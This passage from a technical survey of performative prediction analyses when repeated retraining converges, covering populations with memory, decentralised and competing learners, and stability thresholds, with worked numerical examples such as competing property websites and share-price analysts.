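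People who respond slowly have a different effect from people who never respond. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, analyse data in which a share α is unaffected by the model. In the simplest case, where that share is also constant over time, retraining converges if ε < γ/((1 − α)β). For the linear response above, the error is multiplied each round by:

| Response b | Everyone responds at once | Half update each round | Half never respond |
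|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

When b = 1.2, slow updating only delays the divergence, because everyone eventually responds. If a share of the population never responds, the feedback is permanently weaker and retraining converges.

When the population has no inertia, the learner can add its own. Moving the forecast only a tenth of the way toward each new trip time, as in the earlier example, is the same calculation with δ = 0.1. The learner can also train on older data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* proves that training on the average of the last two datasets raises the limit for guaranteed convergence from 1 to about 1.155. That limit applies to a different measure of feedback strength, which compares the models' predictions instead of their parameters.

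### Groups that respond late

Populations with late groups also fall outside Theorem 4. If two populations differ only in group 1, that difference passes to group 2 in the next round at full size, so the transition map cannot have a sensitivity ε below 1. Brown and colleagues prove separately that retraining converges for these populations whenever the response D(θ) satisfies the memoryless condition ε < γ/β. The latest dataset is an equal mix of responses to the last k models, so the next model's error is at most ρ times the average of the last k errors. The largest error in any k consecutive rounds is therefore at most ρ times the largest in the previous k rounds.

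The learner could instead wait k rounds for every group to catch up before it refits, which multiplies the error by ρ every k rounds. The proven rates are the same, but retraining every round can be faster in practice. If the toy bank had three late groups, retraining every round would eventually cut the error to about 37% of its size every three rounds. Waiting would cut it to 50%, but with one refit instead of three.

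For other transition maps, Brown and colleagues analyse a learner that keeps each model deployed until the population has nearly settled. Their guarantee requires ε/(1 − ε) < γ/(2β), so ε must be below 1/3 when β = γ. This learner needs on the order of log²(1/η) deployments to come within distance η of the stable model, compared with log(1/η) for retraining every round.

Waiting longer between refits can also remove the benefit of memory. In the trip-time example, suppose half the drivers reconsider each day. If the app holds each forecast for two days, each refit multiplies the error by −0.875, and the forecasts still converge. If it holds each forecast for three days, 87.5% of drivers have responded before the next refit, which multiplies the error by about −1.19, and the forecasts diverge.

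Brown and colleagues compared the two schedules by adding three late groups to the credit simulation. Each group began as a copy of the same 18,357 people, and each run lasted 300 rounds, with ε set to 1, 25 or 75. All three values are far above the guaranteed range for the memoryless simulation. Retraining every round converged sooner in every setting they tried, while waiting took fewer refits at ε = 1 and 25. At those two values, accuracy was high long before the models stopped changing, and the schedules differed little. At ε = 75, accuracy rose much more slowly under waiting.

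The simulation also measured how much a group gains by learning about a new model early. The groups started out identical, so any gap between them came from timing alone. At ε = 25, the earliest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the latest group over the first ten rounds when the bank retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it waited before retraining. Brown and colleagues had conjectured that waiting would reduce the disparity, but they found no clear advantage for either schedule. The gap disappeared as the models converged.

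For reinforcement learning, Rank and colleagues propose a compromise between retraining every round and waiting several rounds, then training only on the final samples. Their method holds each policy for several rounds but trains on samples from all of them. This reduces the number of samples needed per round, particularly when the environment changes slowly. In their simulations, the method converged faster than either alternative.

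### Learning from one example at a time

Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, proved that greedy deployment, which releases a new model after every example, can reach the stable model even when the population remembers. In their setting, each example depends on the previous example and on the deployed model, so the examples form a Markov chain that would settle at D(θ) if the model stayed fixed. Because the model keeps changing, every example comes from a population that has not yet settled, and the slope measured on it is biased.

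Shrinking the steps keeps this bias under control, because the model then changes less in the time the population takes to adjust. The proof splits the error in each measured slope into a part that averages to zero and a part that largely cancels between successive rounds. It assumes a smooth and strongly convex loss, a chain that settles quickly enough, and transition probabilities that vary smoothly with the model. It also assumes a limit on how far the slope on a single example can be from the average.

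If εβ/γ is below 1 and the step sizes shrink in proportion to 1/k, the expected squared distance to the stable model also falls in proportion to 1/k. Memory does not change this rate, but a population that settles slowly makes the constant larger. In this theorem, ε is the sensitivity of the settled distribution, so the condition already includes the accumulated effects that Theorem 4 has to account for.

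Small steps can also converge when a population overreacts and then rebounds. Suppose the next outcome is a − 0.9d − 0.95θ, where d is the current outcome and θ is the forecast. Raising the forecast by one unit and holding it there lowers the outcome by 0.95 at first, but by only 0.5 once the swings die out. Full retraining diverges because it multiplies the error by −1.85 each time, while small enough steps converge because they follow the long-run response.

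In one of Li and Wai's experiments, a learner estimated a mean from examples that each blended the previous example with a fresh draw. The squared error fell at the predicted rate of 1/k, and it was smaller with more memory because the blending averaged out some of the noise. In a credit simulation, only five applicants adjusted their features each round, and they moved part of the way toward their best response. Slower adjustment delayed convergence slightly, but the learner still converged to the same solution.

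Li and Wai also consider losses that are not strongly convex, for which a stable model may not be well defined. For these losses, the expected squared slope of the performative risk after K updates is of order log K/√K plus a constant that depends on how strongly the population responds. More data cannot remove that constant, because the learner ignores its own influence on the population.

### Waiting in order to find the optimum

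In *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) aim for the optimal model instead of the stable one. They assume geometric decay and write λ for the share of the old distribution that remains after each round, so λ = 1 − δ. The learner holds each decision for n rounds before updating, which leaves only λⁿ of the old distribution. The required n grows only logarithmically with the desired precision.

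Their guarantees require the long-run loss to be strongly convex. To ensure this, they assume that ρ is below 1/2 and that the loss and the response satisfy mixture dominance. Mixture dominance means that the data produced by the average of two decisions give a loss no higher than an equal mixture of the data from each decision. A response that only shifts every outcome in proportion to the decision meets this condition if the loss is convex.

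A learner that can observe only its loss estimates the slope of that loss by trying small random changes to its decision. With m parameters, it needs about m²/η² rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, to bring the expected squared distance to the optimum below η. If it also knows how the data shift with the decision, about 1/η rounds are enough.

They tested the method with data from SFpark, a San Francisco pilot project that adjusted street-parking prices to keep between 60% and 80% of spaces occupied. For one block of Beach Street in the early afternoon, they estimated that raising the price by one dollar an hour would eventually lower occupancy by about 15 percentage points. They put λ at about 0.959 per week. At that value, only about 28% of the response to a new price would have occurred after eight weeks, which was roughly how often SFpark changed prices.

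In the simulation, both versions of the method brought the block close to the target of 70% occupancy, at lower prices than SFpark had charged. The simulated occupancy followed a straight line fitted to prices and occupancy at the start and end of the pilot, and the more informed version was given the slope of that line. The comparison therefore shows what the city could have gained if the line correctly described real drivers. On one block of Hawthorne Street, occupancy rose with price in the fitted line, and the method did poorly. That slope suggests that the fit reflected changes in demand unrelated to price.

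The version that observed only its loss needed many trials, so it did better when it changed prices every week than when it held them longer. *Two-timescale Derivative Free Optimization for Performative Prediction with Markovian Data* (Liu, Li and Wai, 2023) deals with this trade-off by using every example, including those that arrive while the population is still adjusting. The method allows non-convex losses and needs about 1/η³ samples, up to a logarithmic factor, to bring the expected squared slope of the performative risk below η.

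### Predicting where the population will settle

Waiting for a population to adjust is impractical if it takes months or years. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) estimates the long-run response from the population's recent movements. It assumes that a few parameters μ, such as the means of a normal distribution, describe the data, and that the next μ depends on the current μ and the deployed model. A change in the current μ must cause a smaller change in the next μ, so that the population settles.

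The learner compares recent rounds to estimate how far μ moves when the model changes and how much of a change in μ carries over to the next round. If both numbers are 0.6, as in the diverging case of Example 4, the long-run response is 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5. With several parameters, the same calculation uses matrices. The learner can then estimate the slope of the long-run loss, including the model's effect on the data, and step downhill without waiting for μ to settle. It also makes small random changes to the model so that recent rounds vary enough for these estimates.

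The method needs a history of at least two rounds per model parameter, or at least 20 rounds for a model with ten parameters. If people respond only to a summary, such as a credit score, the learner can estimate their response to that one number instead.

Izzo and colleagues prove that after T deployments, the smallest squared slope reached is of order T^(−1/5) + e^(1/5), up to logarithmic factors, where e is the error in estimating μ. This guarantees a point where the long-run loss is nearly flat, which is the optimum if that loss is convex. The guaranteed rate is slow, since halving the first term takes 32 times as many deployments.

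The method did much better than this in simulations. In one test, the population took 64 rounds to lose 99% of the effect of its previous state, but the learner had only 50 deployments. The method still came close to the optimum, while methods that waited for the population to settle fell well short. In a simulation of spammers who gradually rewrite their messages, it found the optimum in six deployments. Repeated gradient steps that ignored the learner's influence reached the stable model, whose loss was about 10% higher. These tests used simple, smooth responses that suited the method's assumptions.

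*Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to a broad class of nonlinear responses. In one example, a political party adjusts its platform while the platform gradually changes voters' opinions. The paper's algorithm combines fresh samples with an estimate of how sensitive the settled distribution is to the decision. The decision-maker must know or learn this sensitivity, but does not need a full model of the population. Over T rounds, the expected squared slope of the long-run objective falls as 1/√T, the same rate as for ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a fixed distribution with a nonconvex loss.

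## 2022: Several learners and a population without memory

When several learners affect the same people, a rival's retraining can change one learner's data while that learner's own model stays the same. This happens even if the population has no memory.

Theorists have studied three arrangements, which differ in which learners' data respond to which models. The navigation apps all learn from the same traffic, while the universities each see their own applicants. An email company may run regional servers whose users respond only to their own server's spam filter, but it wants every server to end up with the same filter. Narang and colleagues cover the apps and the universities in one framework, since shared data are the case where all the distributions Dᵢ are equal. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents* (Li, Yau and Wai, 2022) studies the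 servers.

### Joint retraining

A stable equilibrium is a list of models X* = (θ₁*, …, θₙ*) in which each θᵢ* has the lowest average loss on the data Dᵢ(X*) when those data and the other learners' models are held fixed.

Narang and colleagues allow a learner's loss to depend on its rivals' models directly as well as through the data. An oil exporter's income, for example, depends on how much the other exporters sell, even if demand stays the same. To retrain jointly with such losses, the learners find an equilibrium of the game on the current data, deploy the equilibrium models, and repeat on the new data. If no loss depends directly on rivals' models, each learner refits separately on its latest data.

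The theorem needs a counterpart of strong convexity for several learners. Write g(X) for the list of slopes at X, where entry i is the slope of learner i's average loss with respect to its own model. On fixed data, the game is strongly monotone with constant γ if, for any two lists of models X and Y,

(g(X) − g(Y)) · (X − Y) ≥ γ‖X − Y‖².

If each learner's loss depends only on its own model, γ is the smallest curvature among the losses. Otherwise, the condition also limits how much one learner's model can directly affect the slope of another's loss.

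Each learner has its own smoothness βᵢ and sensitivity εᵢ, where εᵢ is the most its data can move per unit of change in the whole list of models. Its individual feedback strength is ρᵢ = εᵢβᵢ/γ, and the combined strength is

ρ = √(ρ₁² + … + ρₙ²).

Narang and colleagues prove that if ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and each round of joint retraining multiplies the distance to it by ρ or less.

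The proof extends the one for a single learner. Take two lists of deployed models, X and Y, and let X⁺ and Y⁺ be the lists that retraining produces from them. Write g for the slopes on X's data and h for the slopes on Y's data. After retraining, no learner can improve its own model, so g(X⁺) = 0 and h(Y⁺) = 0. (As before, limits on the allowed models turn these into inequalities without changing the result.) Strong monotonicity on X's data gives

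γ‖X⁺ − Y⁺‖² ≤ (g(X⁺) − g(Y⁺)) · (X⁺ − Y⁺).

Since g(X⁺) and h(Y⁺) are both zero, h(Y⁺) can replace g(X⁺) on the right. The product of two lists is at most the product of their lengths, so dividing by ‖X⁺ − Y⁺‖ leaves

γ‖X⁺ − Y⁺‖ ≤ ‖h(Y⁺) − g(Y⁺)‖.

The right-hand side compares slopes at the same models on two different sets of data. By the theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, learner i's slope differs by at most βᵢ times the distance between Dᵢ(X) and Dᵢ(Y), and so by at most εᵢβᵢ‖X − Y‖. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so

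‖h(Y⁺) − g(Y⁺)‖ ≤ √(ε₁²β₁² + … + εₙ²βₙ²) ‖X − Y‖.

Dividing by γ gives ‖X⁺ − Y⁺‖ ≤ ρ‖X − Y‖. Joint retraining is therefore a contraction when ρ is below 1, and it converges to a unique fixed point by Banach's theorem.

For losses that depend only on a learner's own model, Narang and colleagues give a tighter version of the theorem that uses each learner's own curvature γᵢ instead of the common γ. Suppose two learners each have εᵢβᵢ = 0.8, with curvatures of 1 and 10. The general theorem uses the smaller curvature for both and gives ρ = 1.13, which is too large to guarantee convergence. With separate curvatures, the strengths are 0.8 and 0.08, ρ is about 0.80, and retraining converges.

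### Small steps

Learners can also take one gradient descent step per round instead of refitting completely. For exact gradients, Narang and colleagues prove convergence when ρ is below 1/(2 + √2), or about 0.29. Their main theorem for stochastic gradients, which are estimated from samples, allows any ρ below 1, and a corollary assumes ρ is below 1/2.

The limit for noisy gradients is looser than the limit of 0.29 for exact gradients. Since an exact gradient is a stochastic gradient with no noise, 0.29 can't be the point at which gradient steps start to fail.

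The geometric argument for one learner also applies to several. At distance d from the stable equilibrium, the slopes computed on the equilibrium data lead back toward it with a strength of at least γd, and the shift in the data changes them by at most ργd. So if ρ is below 1 and the slopes do not change too abruptly with the models, small enough steps bring the learners closer to the equilibrium. As ρ approaches 1, the steps must be smaller and convergence is slower.

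### How the limit tightens as learners join

Suppose n analysts forecast the price of one share, and investors buy when forecasts are high. The price is

z = a + λ(θ₁ + … + θₙ),

where θᵢ is analyst i's forecast and λ is the effect of one forecast on the price. Each analyst uses squared error, so retraining sets every forecast equal to the latest price. If all the forecasts are too high by one unit, the next price is too high by nλ, and so are the next forecasts. Retraining multiplies the error by nλ each round.

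The combined ρ is also nλ, so the general theorem is exact in this example. Raising every forecast by one unit moves the list of models by √n and the price by nλ, so each analyst's sensitivity is nλ/√n = λ√n. For squared error β/γ = 1, and combining n equal strengths multiplies by another √n, which gives nλ.

With λ = 0.15 and a = 10, the number of analysts makes the following difference.

| Analysts | Error multiplied each round by | Stable forecast | Rounds to halve the error |
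|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 11.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 18.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 40 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 100 | 7 |
| 7 | 1.05 | −200 | never |

With seven analysts, a stable equilibrium exists at −200, but retraining moves the forecasts away from it. The failure is hard to see at first. If all the forecasts start at zero, the next three rounds give 10, 19 and 27.1 with six analysts, and 10, 20.5 and 31.5 with seven. With six analysts the forecasts approach 100, while with seven they rise without limit.

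The limit tightens here because every new analyst adds influence. If n analysts shared a fixed readership instead, each might have an influence of only 0.9/n, and retraining would multiply the error by 0.9 regardless of their number. In this example, that factor depends on the total influence of the forecasts on the price.

### Who affects whom

The combined ρ can also exceed 1 even when retraining converges. Suppose four banks serve entirely separate customers, so no bank affects another, and each has a feedback strength of 0.6. Every bank's retraining converges, but the combined ρ is √(4 × 0.36) = 1.2.

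Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, avoid this by recording each pairwise effect in a matrix Γ. Entry Γᵢⱼ bounds how far learner i's best model moves per unit of change in learner j's model. If e₁, …, eₙ are the learners' current errors, learner i's next error is at most

Γᵢ₁e₁ + … + Γᵢₙeₙ.

After t rounds, the errors are at most Γᵗ times the initial errors, so they shrink to zero if the spectral radius of Γ is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest factor by which each multiplication by Γ scales a list of numbers in the long run. For the four banks, Γ has 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its spectral radius is 0.6.

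Mahrous and Di Pietro give the example of a ring of k learners, where each learner's data depend only on its neighbour's model, with strength c. An error travels around the ring and shrinks by a factor of c at every step, so the spectral radius is c. The combined ρ is c√k, so a condition based on it is too strict by a factor of √k. In the share price example, every entry of Γ is λ, and the spectral radius is nλ, the same as ρ. The matrix therefore helps most when influence is unevenly spread.

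Errors can grow in some rounds even when the spectral radius is below 1. Suppose two learners each have a strength of 0.5 with respect to their own models, and the first also affects the second with strength 4. If only the first learner starts with an error, of size 1, the second learner's error can be 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1.25 in the next five rounds. The spectral radius is 0.5, but a company that saw only the first two or three rounds might conclude that retraining had failed. Mahrous and Di Pietro show a simulated case in which errors grow and then decline in the same way.

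For a spectral radius of 1 + s, where s is positive, they also construct a family of problems in which every learning rule, however clever, accumulates excess loss in proportion to the number of rounds, for up to about 1/(2s) rounds. A hidden sign determines whether the equilibrium lies far in one direction or far in the other, and the data are too noisy for any learner to reliably tell which, even if the learners share all their data.

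This is weaker evidence for a sharp threshold than it first appears. The convergence theorem assumes exact data, while the negative result depends on noise whose variance grows as s shrinks. The same calculation gives the same bound for a spectral radius of 1 − s, because the two possible equilibria are just as far apart and the noise hides the sign just as well. The construction shows that learning from very noisy data is hard just above and just below the threshold. Mahrous and Di Pietro do not claim that every system above the threshold is unlearnable, and they suggest that partial updates could stabilise some.

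### Learners that must agree on one model

The email company wants a single spam filter θ. A common model is stable if it has the lowest average loss on the data that arises across all the servers when every server uses it. Li and colleagues study how the servers could reach such a model without a central computer, when each can communicate only with its neighbours in a network.

In each round, server i deploys its current model θᵢ and receives one example from its own users, who have already reacted to that model. It then updates by

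θᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼθⱼ − η × (slope of the loss at θᵢ on the new example),

where η is the step size. The first term is a weighted average of the server's model and its neighbours' models. The weights Wᵢⱼ are symmetric and add up to 1 for each server. This is greedy deployment, as in the work on one learner, with averaging added. The servers take no account of their users' reactions, and the models they deploy along the way differ from one another.

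Let εᵢ be the sensitivity of server i's users. Li and colleagues prove that there is exactly one stable common model, and that retraining on all the data together would converge to it, if the average sensitivity satisfies

ε_avg < γ/β.

If the common model changes by one unit, the slope on server i's data changes by at most εᵢβ, so the average slope changes by at most ε_avg β. The rest of the proof is the same as for one learner. At or above the threshold, some problems that meet the same assumptions diverge.

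The condition is the same as for a single learner, except that an average across the servers replaces ε. A server with highly reactive users can therefore still converge if the other servers' users are less reactive. Three servers with strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.4 have an average of 0.8 and converge together, although the last one might diverge alone. If the last server's strength were 2.6, the average would be 1.2, and in the worst case all three would diverge, including the two that would have converged alone.

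Li and colleagues point out that their condition is looser than the one in Narang and colleagues' theorem. With equal sensitivities, that theorem requires ε below γ/(β√n), which for 25 learners is a fifth of γ/β. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the servers' search for agreement, but much of it comes from the slack in the combined ρ, seen earlier in the example of the four separate banks. If each server's users respond only to that server, and the servers do not have to agree, they all converge whenever the largest εᵢ is below γ/β. Agreement replaces the largest sensitivity in this condition with the average, which loosens the condition only when the sensitivities differ.

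The decentralised algorithm converges under the same condition on ε_avg. With step sizes proportional to 1/t, the expected squared distance between the servers' average model and the stable one falls as 1/t. The squared disagreement between the servers falls faster, as 1/t². A poorly connected network or very different groups of users can slow convergence in the early rounds, but their effect fades faster than that of sampling noise. In the long run, the error due to noise is proportional to 1/n, so using 25 servers reduces it as much as using 25 examples per step on one server.

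### Experiments with 25 servers

Li and colleagues first tested the algorithm with 25 agents in a ring, each communicating only with its two neighbours. The agents had to estimate a mean, and agent i's data came from a normal distribution with mean 10 + εᵢθᵢ and variance 50. When ε_avg, the average of the εᵢ, was 0.9, below the threshold of 1, the models approached the stable value of 100, and both error and disagreement fell at the predicted rates. When ε_avg was 1.01, 1.05 or 1.1, the models diverged.

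In another run the average sensitivity was still 0.9, but one agent with a sensitivity of 1.01 learned alone, cut off from the network. Its loss grew without limit, while the losses of connected agents with similar sensitivities did not. This is direct evidence that averaging can stabilise a learner.

The other test used Spambase, a public dataset of 4,601 emails with 48 features each. Each of 25 servers had 138 emails for training, and simulated users shifted their features in the direction of their server's model. The average sensitivity was 0.01, 0.1 or 1, and sensitivities ranged from 0.4 to 1.6 times the average. The servers converged to a common filter in all three cases. Accuracy fell as users became more reactive, but the filter was more accurate than one trained on emails from before anyone reacted.

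These runs give little evidence of where the threshold lies for spam filters. The penalty that guarantees strong convexity had a weight of only 0.0001, so all three average sensitivities were probably far above the theorem's limit. The credit simulation of Perdomo and colleagues also converged well outside the range where convergence was guaranteed.

Later work has kept the dependence on an average. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction*, study federated learning, where a central server combines models from many clients without collecting their data. Their learners solve two nested problems, such as fitting a model and tuning the settings used to fit it, and the data for both can react. The condition for convergence has the form

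C₁ε̄_d + C₂ε̄_cε̄_d < γ,

where ε̄_d and ε̄_c are the average sensitivities of the inner and outer data, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the losses. The averages weight each client by its importance in the combined model. A client with very reactive users therefore threatens stability more if the server gives it a large weight.

### Partial cooperation

Learners can also cooperate to some degree, which places them between rivals who ignore each other and servers that must agree. Wang, Yau and Wai (2023), in *Network Effects in Performative Prediction Games*, describe such learners with two networks, one for which learners cooperate and one for whose models affect whose data. The two need not match, since a hospital might share models with a distant partner while its patients respond to the model of the hospital next door.

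Wang and colleagues connect the existence of a stable equilibrium to the strength of cooperation, and show that distributed stochastic gradient descent finds the equilibrium under their condition. They also calculate how the equilibrium changes when the data change, and find that the size of each learner's change depends on how central it is in the network. Mahrous and Di Pietro describe their condition as necessary and sufficient, but specific to a model with linear responses and squared error.

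A small example shows how cooperation can have a threshold of its own. Suppose two learners have separate data with feedback strengths of 0.5 and 1.2. If they ignore each other, the second diverges. Now let each learner set its next model to a weighted average of two numbers: the best fit to its own data, and the other learner's last model. Both learners converge if the weight on the other's model is more than 0.25 and less than 1. At a weight of 0.5, the long-run factor is about 0.95, so cooperation has made the system stable but slow. (At a weight of exactly 1, the learners only swap models and never use their data.)

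### Sensitivities that learners can measure

To check the condition on the combined ρ, learners need to know βᵢ and εᵢ, and they may be able to observe neither. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, try to remove both constants. A learner chooses its own loss, but βᵢ can still depend on data that have not yet appeared. In linear regression, for example, the slope of the loss is 2x(θ·x − y), which changes faster as the features x get larger, so bounding that change requires bounding how far the population might move. To measure εᵢ, learners must estimate Wasserstein distances, which again takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of values in each example.

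Zhong and colleagues measure the effect on the slope directly. Their sensitivity ε̂ᵢ is the most that learner i's average slope can change, at fixed models, per unit of change in the models that generated the data. In the proof of the theorem on joint retraining, the data enter only through this change in slope, and εᵢβᵢ is just an upper bound on it. Replacing εᵢβᵢ by ε̂ᵢ therefore gives a condition that is never stricter:

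√(ε̂₁² + … + ε̂ₙ²) < γ.

With finite samples, they require twice the left-hand side to be below γ.

They then turn the condition into an algorithm. After each deployment, each learner divides the change in its loss's slope between the old and new data by the change in the models, and uses the largest ratio yet as its estimate of ε̂ᵢ. It then adds to its loss a penalty proportional to ‖θᵢ‖², large enough to raise γ to 2.1 times the combined estimate, before refitting and deploying again.

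The guarantee does not cover every map, despite the phrase "arbitrary data distribution maps." If the data jump when a model crosses some cutoff, as with the bank's penalty rate at a predicted risk of 5%, ε̂ᵢ is infinite and no penalty is large enough. The algorithm also estimates sensitivity only from changes that have already happened, and a later one may be larger. Rivals would have to share their estimates, since each penalty depends on everyone's sensitivity. Mahrous and Di Pietro warn that the effect of a rival's model on a learner's data is hard to estimate, because an outside event can affect both.

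The penalty also changes the equilibrium. With seven analysts and λ = 0.15, the algorithm would more than double the curvature, so each round would multiply the error by about 0.48. Retraining would converge, but to a forecast of 8.7 and a price of 19.1. Every analyst would be wrong by more than half the price and would have no reason to change, because the penalty outweighs the error. Among penalties with the same curvature, a quadratic one minimises an upper bound on how far the equilibrium moves, as Zhong and colleagues prove, but that bound can still be large.

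Their experiments compared the algorithm with ordinary joint retraining and four gradient-based methods, two of which aim for Nash equilibria. In a simulated contest between two forecasting platforms, the new algorithm settled within five rounds, with a total prediction error of 0.027, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for joint retraining. The algorithm's error was the same to four decimal places at all four levels of sensitivity they tested. Perhaps the penalty held the models so close to zero that they barely affected the data, though Zhong and colleagues credit the algorithm's ability to adapt.

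Another test simulated 28 oil-exporting countries that adjust their exports, starting from trade data for 2021. At the lowest sensitivity, total revenue was about $618 billion with the new algorithm, $433 billion with the best alternative and $85 billion with joint retraining. But high total revenue is weak evidence that competitors have reached equilibrium. With 28 exporters, a cost of $10 a barrel and a linear demand curve that reaches zero at $147.27, the standard theory of competition in quantities predicts a price of about $15, because each country gains by selling more at the others' expense. The penalty discourages this kind of competition by discouraging countries from changing their exports. Joint retraining may have earned less because it came closer to the equilibrium of the original game.

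In the last test, Uber and Lyft adjusted their prices in 11 parts of Boston, with demand following a logistic curve. The algorithm settled within ten rounds, and total revenue was between $16,246 and $65,560 higher than with the best alternative, with prices about 5% lower. As with the oil exporters, Zhong and colleagues compared total revenue, which does not measure how far the prices were from a stable equilibrium without the added penalty.

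## 2022 to 2023: Why learners that are stable alone can be unstable together

Two learners can diverge when both retrain, even though each would converge if the other left its model alone. Suppose two property websites estimate what the homes listed with them will sell for, and buyers look at both sites before making an offer. If θ₁ is site 1's estimate for a typical home and θ₂ is site 2's, homes on site 1 sell for

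a + bθ₁ + cθ₂,

and homes on site 2 sell for a + bθ₂ + cθ₁. Here b is the effect of a site's own estimate and c is the effect of its rival's. The buyers have no memory, because prices depend only on the estimates now online. With squared error, retraining sets each site's next estimate equal to its latest sale price.

Let b be 0.6, and choose a so that estimates of $300,000 on both sites are correct. Site 1 starts $10,000 too high, and site 2 starts at the correct value. The table gives site 1's error in thousands of dollars.

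| Round | Site 2 never retrains | Both retrain, c = 0.3 | Both retrain, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 13.0 |

The first round looks the same in all three cases. But at c = 0.5, site 2 has raised its estimate by $5,000 by then, and that increase feeds back into site 1's prices from the next round on.

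Each round multiplies the sum of the two errors by b + c and their difference by b − c. When b and c are positive, the sites therefore converge only if b + c is below 1. With b = 0.6, the factors are 0.9 and 0.3 when c = 0.3, so the sites converge. When c = 0.5, the factors are 1.1 and 0.1, so the sum of the errors grows each round unless it starts at zero.

### How a rival acts as memory

Write xₜ for site 1's error in round t and yₜ for site 2's. Site 2 retrains on prices that both sites influenced in the round before, so

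yₜ = byₜ₋₁ + cxₜ₋₁.

The same formula gives yₜ₋₁ in terms of yₜ₋₂ and xₜ₋₂, and so on back to the start. Substituting repeatedly removes site 2's earlier errors:

yₜ = c(xₜ₋₁ + bxₜ₋₂ + b²xₜ₋₃ + …),

apart from a term bᵗy₀ that fades away. Site 1's sale price differs from $300,000 by bxₜ + cyₜ, which is now

bxₜ + c²(xₜ₋₁ + bxₜ₋₂ + b²xₜ₋₃ + …).

So site 1's data depend on every estimate it has published. With b = 0.6 and c = 0.5, the weight is 0.6 on the current estimate, 0.25 on the last one, then 0.15, 0.09 and so on. An old estimate on site 1 changed the prices on site 2, site 2 fitted its model to those prices, and that model now affects the prices on site 1. The effect passes between the sites twice, so the weights on past estimates include a factor of c². Setting c = −0.5 would therefore give the same weights, but the two estimates would drift apart instead of rising together.

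The weights on old estimates shrink by a factor of b each round, much as they do in a population with geometric decay. But under geometric decay, any weight on old models comes out of the weight on the current one, so memory leaves the long-run response unchanged. A rival adds to that response. If site 1 raises its estimate by one unit and keeps it there, its prices eventually rise by

b + c²/(1 − b),

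which is 0.825 when c = 0.3 and 1.225 when c = 0.5. For positive b and c, with b below 1, this total is below 1 exactly when b + c is. A site that tested its influence by changing its estimate for a single round would measure 0.6 in both cases and could wrongly conclude that retraining was safe. To find the larger number, it would have to keep the change in place until its rival had adjusted.

When the learners share their data, the match with a population that remembers can be exact. Suppose two analysts forecast the same share price, and each forecast has an effect of b on it. Both retrain on the last price, so the rival's forecast always equals the last price, and the next price is

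a + b × (own forecast) + b × (last price).

With a = 1, this formula and its threshold of 1/2 are the same as in Brown and colleagues' Example 4, where a single learner faces a population with memory and ε = b. An analyst who saw only its own forecasts and the prices could not tell whether investors remembered earlier forecasts or a rival was retraining on the same prices. The analyst could tell the difference only if the rival stopped retraining, because the price would then depend on the analyst's current forecast alone.

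### What the thresholds miss

If b = 0 and c = 0.9, each site's prices respond only to its rival's estimate. Site 1's error goes from 10 to 0, then to 8.1, 0 and 6.6, because 81% of each error returns two rounds later. The sites converge even though their combined ρ is √(0.81 + 0.81), about 1.27. Like the four separate banks, this example shows that the condition of Narang and colleagues is sufficient but not necessary.

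In linear problems with squared error, the spectral radius of Mahrous and Di Pietro's matrix is never larger than the combined ρ. For the two sites, the spectral radius is b + c, which gives the correct answer in every case so far.

Even the spectral radius can wrongly suggest instability, because the matrix contains the size of each effect but not its direction. Let b = 0.6 again, and suppose that a higher estimate on site 2 raises prices on site 1 by 0.5 per unit, while a higher estimate on site 1 lowers prices on site 2 by the same amount. An error on site 1 then returns through site 2 with a weight of −0.25, which counteracts the original error. The errors shrink by a factor of about 0.78 per round in the long run, although the matrix still has a spectral radius of 1.1.

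### Learners that retrain at different speeds

So far, both sites have retrained in the same rounds. If site 2 instead retrains many times between site 1's updates, its estimate settles before site 1 collects its next data. Those data then depend only on site 1's current estimate, not its earlier ones, with a response of b + c²/(1 − b). If site 2 hardly ever retrains, its estimate is effectively constant, and the response is just b. A rival therefore acts as memory only if it adjusts at about the same speed as the learner.

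The next table gives the size of the factor that multiplies errors in the long run under three schedules. When the learners take turns, each retrains once per cycle, and learner 2 retrains on data that already reflects learner 1's new model. In the last column, learner 2 converges fully between learner 1's updates.

| b | c | Retrain together | Take turns | Learner 2 settles first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
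| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| −0.6 | −0.5 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Changing the schedule does not stabilize the property sites, because their errors reinforce each other in any order. The last row could describe two navigation apps on the same roads, where either app's forecast of a slow trip makes the trip faster. If the apps retrain at the same time, both correct for the same error and overshoot. If they take turns, the second app retrains on data that already reflects the first app's correction.

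In these examples, speed affects whether the learners converge but not where. They only refit to the latest data, so any point where they settle is a stable equilibrium. The end point can change if the slower side learns to anticipate the faster side's reaction, as Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues show in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021).

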